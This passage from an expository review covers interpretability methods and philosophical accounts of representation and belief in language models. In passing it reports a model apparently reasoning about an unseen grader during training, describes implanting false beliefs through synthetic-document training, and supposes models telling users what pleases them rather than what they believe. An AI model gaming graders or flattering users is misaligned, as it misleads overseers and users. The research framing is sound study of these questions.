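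Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a later test on safety tasks where about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

A fluent answer may also come from the decoder's own knowledge. Given the states for "The capital of Poland is", a decoder might find only "Poland" in them and supply "Warsaw" itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of them correctly from the original text alone, and a decoder with access to activations also scored 64%. For Ministral, the scores were 68% from the text alone and 61% with activations.

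Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. For most kinds of fact, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's. When the decoder had information that the target model lacked, it often used that information in its answers.

One check is to swap the target's states while keeping everything else the same, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does for a related method. If the decoder's answer never changes, it does not depend on the states. But this check would not settle the Warsaw case, because a decoder given a state from a prompt about France would answer "Paris" whether it had extracted the capital or only the country from that state.

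Facts that only the target model has learned make a better test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then prompted them with only a person's name. Decoders trained before the models learned these facts recovered about 14% of them from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained decoder recovered about 5% from the open models. The trained decoders had never been given these facts, so they read at least some of them from the states. For the Warsaw state, the equivalent test would be to train the target model to output "Kraków" and check whether the decoder does too.

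### Descriptions that can rebuild a state

Natural language autoencoders provide a different check on descriptions. One model, the verbalizer, describes an internal state *h* in English, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as the average of

- 1 − cos(*ĥ*, *h*),

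where *ĥ* is the rebuilt state. The value is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Researchers already use this method to examine models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it turned up cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how much descriptions of a model's internal states reveal. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its internal states than when it read the text itself. The states therefore carried information that the model did not report when asked directly.

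However, the descriptions contain many false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but included more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Even the version that worked checks claims against the text the model was reading, and a claim can be true of that text without describing anything in the model's internal state.

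Successful reconstruction does not guarantee a correct description either. A text can pick out a state without explaining it, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests. Bazzani and Mossing note that a verbalizer could repeat the passage that produced the state. The verbalizer and reconstructor could also come to use some English words as a private code, in which "coffee" helped the reconstructor rebuild a state even if the word's ordinary meaning misdescribed it. Training starts from ordinary explanations written by another language model, which makes such a code less likely but does not rule it out.

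### What models report about themselves

Researchers can also ask a model what is in its own states. In concept injection, a researcher adds a direction for some concept to the model's activations and asks whether it notices anything. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2025 that models can sometimes detect this steering and describe the concept.

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence by itself, because adding a "coffee" direction makes a model more likely to mention coffee anyway. Reporting that something has changed is better evidence, provided that the model rarely reports this when nobody has changed anything. Without that condition, a model that always answered "yes" would be counted as detecting every injection.

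Karvonen and colleagues cite other work which found that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than a different model could. This suggests that models have some special access to their own computations, but their reports can still be incomplete. Qwen3-8B, for example, had difficulty reporting the information its own states carried about a writer's native language.

Philosophers describe this ability as having higher-order representations, which are representations of one's own representations. A state about coffee is first-order, and a state about the coffee state being active is higher-order. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Patrick Butlin argues in a 2026 article that there is prima facie but inconclusive evidence that language models have higher-order representations. The evidence is hard to interpret because a coffee state could lead directly to the words "I am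 thinking about coffee", with no further state that represents it. To show that a further state exists, researchers would have to change the supposed higher-order state and find that the model's reports about coffee thoughts change while its answers about coffee stay the same.

### Contents that no human concept fits

All these methods describe internal states in words that people already have. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of those states might be partly or fully alien, because training rewards a model for tracking whatever helps with prediction. A text-only model learns from human writing, but it need not divide the world into the same categories as the writers did.

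In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They ask whether researchers keep finding familiar concepts because models mostly contain them or because the methods search for them. Probes need labels that people have chosen, and researchers usually judge even an autoencoder's features by whether they can name them. These methods would miss unfamiliar representations even if they were common.

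This is a good criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that such contents exist. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that most ways of sorting an infinite set of states have no description, because the set has uncountably many subsets and there are only countably many finite descriptions. They accept that almost all of these subsets are arbitrary and play no role in a model. The same reasoning would apply to the positions of a thermometer's column, without showing that thermometers have alien concepts.

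Under one proposal, a convincing candidate for an internal state that human words can't describe should have three properties: researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it has reliable effects, and attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results. One hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late step that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly fits these cases, but the feature might represent something more exact.

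Inconsistent labels alone would not show that internal states can't be put into human words, because autoencoder features vary so much from one training run to the next. A feature that nobody can name may be a by-product of the method. There is also some evidence of overlap with human concepts. Xu and colleagues found that a strong model's pattern of similarities between concepts correlated with people's judgements.

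The Othello research suggests a position between the two. Researchers first looked for "black" and "white" discs and missed the model's own categories, "mine" and "yours", as Pierucci and colleagues would expect. But the right distinction was easy to put into words once somebody had thought of it. People can also learn distinctions that their language does not mark, as English speakers do when they learn the separate Russian words for light and dark blue. Unfamiliar content therefore counts as untranslatable only if people still cannot form a concept for it after studying many examples of it and the effects of changing it.

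## When is an internal state mistaken, and when is it a belief?

A feature that responds to "coffin" might be a coffee feature misfiring, or a feature for the letters "coff" working properly. To choose between these labels, we have to decide when the feature would be wrong. An internal state that could never be wrong would only be a cause of what the model does next. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that learning from mistakes requires misrepresentation, and that misrepresentation explains why some actions fail.

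### Where a standard of correctness comes from

Suppose a language model writes "The key to the cabinets are missing." One of its internal states becomes active before plural verbs, usually because the subject is plural, but sometimes because a plural noun stands closer to the verb than the singular subject does. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. If the state means whatever it carries information about, it covers both cases and is never wrong. Later layers choose a plural verb in both cases, so the way they use the state doesn't settle whether it is wrong in the second. Probes and interventions could establish when the state becomes active and how later layers use it without showing that it was ever wrong.

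The main positions find a standard of correctness elsewhere:

| Source of the standard | What went wrong in "The key to the cabinets are missing" |
|---|---|
| Public norms | The verb breaks a rule of English, but the state that caused it is neither right nor wrong |
| Selection | Training kept the state because it carried the number of the subject, and here it failed to do so |
| Purpose | People use the model to write correct English, and the state did not do its part |
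| Interpretation | The model's behaviour makes most sense if it matches verbs to subjects, so here it took the subject to be plural |

Structural theorists also need one of these standards, because a set of states that matches one domain badly may match another well. A bad match is a mistake only if the states were supposed to match that domain.

### Tracing a mistake

Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether a wrong internal value caused a wrong output. For this sentence, the test has four steps:

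1. Find the error: the subject is singular, but the model chose "are".
2. Use a probe to check whether the state carries the value "plural".
3. Change the state until the probe reads "singular", leaving the other information in it alone.
4. Run the rest of the model and see whether it now chooses "is".

The invented probe from the earlier agreement example had the weights *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0. If the state here is *h* = (1, 0.5), then *w* · *h* = 1, and the probe gives a probability of 0.73 for "plural". Subtracting twice the part of the state that lies along *w* reverses the value:

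- (1, 0.5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, −1.1).

The probability of "plural" is now 0.27. If the model switches to "is", Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence that the state misrepresented the subject's number and so caused the error.

The second step is essential because the fourth can succeed even when the state was correct. Pushing the state towards "singular" may produce a singular verb even if the original mistake happened in a later layer. If the probe had already decoded "singular" before the push, the state would have been right, and the mistake would have come from how a later process used it.

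The test also depends on an assumption about what the state represents. Suppose it represents the number of the nearest noun. "Cabinets" is plural, so the state is accurate, and the error occurs in later layers that rely on the wrong noun. All four steps would still give the same results. Millière and Buckner accept this, and say the test can be used only after a theory of content has supplied a candidate content and a standard of correctness. For grammatical number, selection during training supplies a plausible standard. Verbs in the training text mostly agree with their subjects, so training would favour a state that tracked the subject over one that tracked the nearest noun.

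### Two answers in one state

A single state can also carry two values for the same thing. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, sums such as 327 + 471 and examined its state at the equals sign. They trained some probes to read the first digit the model was about to print, and others the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, the best probes of each kind were right more than 90% of the time. The model got about half of these sums wrong, so the best probes for the correct digit must have been right on roughly 80% or more of those.

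One of the successful probes projected the state onto a plane and read the digit from the angle θ:

- digit = 10θ / 2π.

A probe might find the right digit by reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues tested for this at an early layer, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. The correct first digit of the sum became readable only much later in the model, so the probes were probably not doing the addition. Sun and colleagues think the state contains "partial, noisy information" about the right answer rather than a clean copy of it, and that a trained probe can refine this information while the model fails to decode it fully.

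A disagreement between the two readings suggests that the model is about to make a mistake, so comparing them can serve as an error detector. Such detectors were over 90% accurate on plain sums and 80 to 90% on the steps of word problems. Detectors trained only on plain sums still reached about 85% on the word problems.

Under the use condition, the model more plausibly represents the printed digit than the correct one, because the printed digit agrees with what the model does. If the state's function is to carry the sum, the model has misrepresented the sum. But the state might only mean "about to print 7", which would be accurate. The information about the correct digit did not determine the answer, and Sun and colleagues did not alter it to test whether anything else in the model depends on it.

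They did find that the model benefits little from this information when asked to redo its work. A detector flagged suspicious steps in the word problems, and they asked the model to try those steps again. With the best wording of the request, the model corrected only 11.8% of the 178 real errors that the detector had caught. This is weak evidence against the claim that the model represents the right answer and merely fails to print it. A teleosemanticist could still make that claim if training kept the noisy information because it usually helps the model add correctly.

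### From values to whole propositions

A state that is only about Warsaw is neither true nor false, whereas the proposition that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers argues that researchers should look for propositional attitudes. These combine a proposition with a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

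Attributing a belief to a model requires identifying both a proposition and the model's attitude toward it. Active concepts don't identify the proposition, since features for "Warsaw", "capital" and "Poland" might all be active when a model reads "Warsaw is not the capital of Poland". The attitude matters because a model might treat the same proposition as a fact, as a goal or as something that a character in a story thinks, and would behave differently in each case. Chalmers includes "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, so a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70.

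Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would list another system's attitudes as they change. In his example of a chess program, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgement (with a confidence of 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that Warsaw is in Poland arguably also believes that Warsaw is in Poland or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests that a log could be limited to judgements that are active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations. Inactive beliefs would be in the weights.

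Current methods are a long way from this. In work Chalmers describes, Feng and colleagues (2024) combined probes for names, countries and the binding between them to produce entries such as "LivesIn(Greg, Italy)". The researchers had to decide in advance which kinds of proposition to look for. The entries also record what a text says, which a model can track without believing it. Many models now write out their reasoning in whole sentences before answering, but this reasoning often misdescribes what led to the answer.

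Degrees of confidence are hard to measure as well. If a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.7 after "The capital of Poland is", some of the remaining 0.3 may belong to continuations such as "the city of Warsaw". The model's confidence that Warsaw is the capital could therefore be much higher than 0.7. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner summarize, argue that there is no reliable way to infer a model's confidence in a proposition from its token probabilities.

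### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mark that distinguishes sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose four standards, each of which a candidate can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the mark is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: the mark is consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations. If it is "true" for "Paris is in France", it should be "false" for "Paris is not in France".
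- Uniformity: the same way of reading the mark works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the mark when it chooses what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy on easy questions as a starting point, even though beliefs can be false. Training text filled with falsehoods, for example, would give a model reasonable but mistaken beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but reasonableness is harder to test than truth, and true beliefs are what would explain a model's success. Once researchers can reliably read the mark, they can look for false beliefs.

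Researchers have already gone wrong by relying on accuracy alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using statements without negations. The probes correctly classified over 80% of the statements about common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on the common facts fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in general. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are nearly as coherent as truth.

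This last problem is hard to remove. To check accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth is undisputed, and common opinion is correct about most of these. A candidate could therefore meet all four standards and still track what people generally say rather than what is true. Statements about Australia's capital would help to separate the two if the people who wrote the training text were usually wrong about it.

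### Truth directions and implanted facts

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes to test language models against these four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their states along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. They were only moderately coherent. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across domains. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads.

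This is considerably better than the earlier failures with negation. The result for use is weaker than it sounds, because steering alone doesn't show that the model normally relies on a direction. Moderate coherence is also hard to interpret, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not say how much coherence is enough.

Another approach is to give a model a false belief and test how firmly it holds that belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. The researchers compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

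Besides asking the model for the temperature, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. They also told the model that someone had trained it on something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they compared the model's internal states for the claim with its states for true statements.

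| Method | Used the claim in other tasks | Withstood challenges | Internal states resembled those for real knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | No | No |
| Direct edits | Seldom | No | No |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Often, but not for claims that contradicted basic knowledge |

If training on synthetic documents makes a model's state for a false claim look like its states for true ones, the truth direction tracks what the model treats as true, even when that is false. A belief should behave this way, and this is a clear case of a model representing a whole false proposition as true. The result doesn't rule out that the direction tracks what the training documents present as true, since they agreed with the implanted claim.

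Some implanted claims had mixed effects. One model used the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated it. Instability also occurs without implanted claims. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal et al., 2025) reports moderate inconsistency in how models respond when users challenge their answers, even in models that are accurate or well calibrated.

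### Acting on a belief

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Levinstein treat this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. They argue that models satisfy the main conditions for representation under informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. But belief also requires dispositions to act. Roughly, to believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were the capital, so a system with no goals could not have beliefs in this sense.

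The best evidence of such dispositions comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still have doubts, because an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, it usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour may reflect competing influences from training and instructions more than a unified set of goals. The point about prompts seems weak, because employees also pursue goals that others give them. External memory partly solves the problem of forgetting between sessions. The worry about competing influences is more serious, because they would make it unclear which goals a supposed belief serves.

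Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the charge of instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. Researchers could test the second reply with a good truth direction. If a model changes its answer under pressure while its internal mark stays the same, it is probably giving an answer it does not believe. If the mark changes too, the pressure has affected the model's internal state as well as its answer.

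Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system when doing so explains its behaviour well enough, so they do not need to find an internal mark of belief. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that we can see that chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. But a ticket machine can answer a question about when the next train leaves, and few people would conclude that it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever therefore have to show that chatbots answer questions in the fuller sense that people do. Goldstein and Levinstein think the matter is easier to settle for representationalists, who require suitable internal states, because researchers have full access to a model's internals. They leave the overall question open.

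In *Representation and Agency*, Shea explains why realists should require an agent's representations to be coherent. Interpretationists can attribute representations only to something that behaves fairly coherently, so their view already includes some coherence, but realists have to add it to their account of agency. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends. Unless the person weighs these goals fairly consistently, each action will undo what the last one achieved. The mechanisms that prevent this become more important as an agent's planning becomes more complex.

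Shea applies this requirement to agents, not to representation in general, so a state in a simple system can be mistaken even if nothing keeps it coherent with other states. The model with the false law of gravity may have had an internal state that misrepresented gravity, but the requirement suggests that it did not clearly have a belief about gravity if it used the law in one task and rejected it in another.

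### Whose belief would it be?

Goldstein and Levinstein associate questions about representation mainly with the network, and questions about action mainly with the chatbot that developers build on it. What the network represents can differ from what the chatbot says, because one network can write in the voices of many characters. One character could say "Sydney" while the network relies on a state that carries "Canberra".

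The prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' study are a real example of such a split. Given a persuasive prompt, they used a false claim in many tasks, but their internal states still differed from those for real knowledge. An interpretationist could say the character created by the prompt believed the claim for as long as its behaviour remained consistent. A representationalist would say the network was only acting as if the claim were true. The usual assistant character is a harder case, because post-training shapes the network to produce that character by default. The character's beliefs would then mostly match the network's, except when the assistant says what will please the user.

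Systems with memory and tools add more candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system or a process of tool use that extends over time. Suppose Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, and an agent that arranges embassy visits there has recorded the move in a file of notes. Its network still produces "Warsaw" for the capital, but the agent reads the file before it books anything. The network's state is mistaken if its function is to carry the name of the capital. The system as a whole acts reliably on the truth, so it is the best candidate for believing that the capital is Kraków. If the agent sometimes skipped the file, it might book a hotel in one city and a meeting in the other. A rule that it must always read the file first would be a simple coherence mechanism of the kind Shea describes,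 and could be part of the software around the network.
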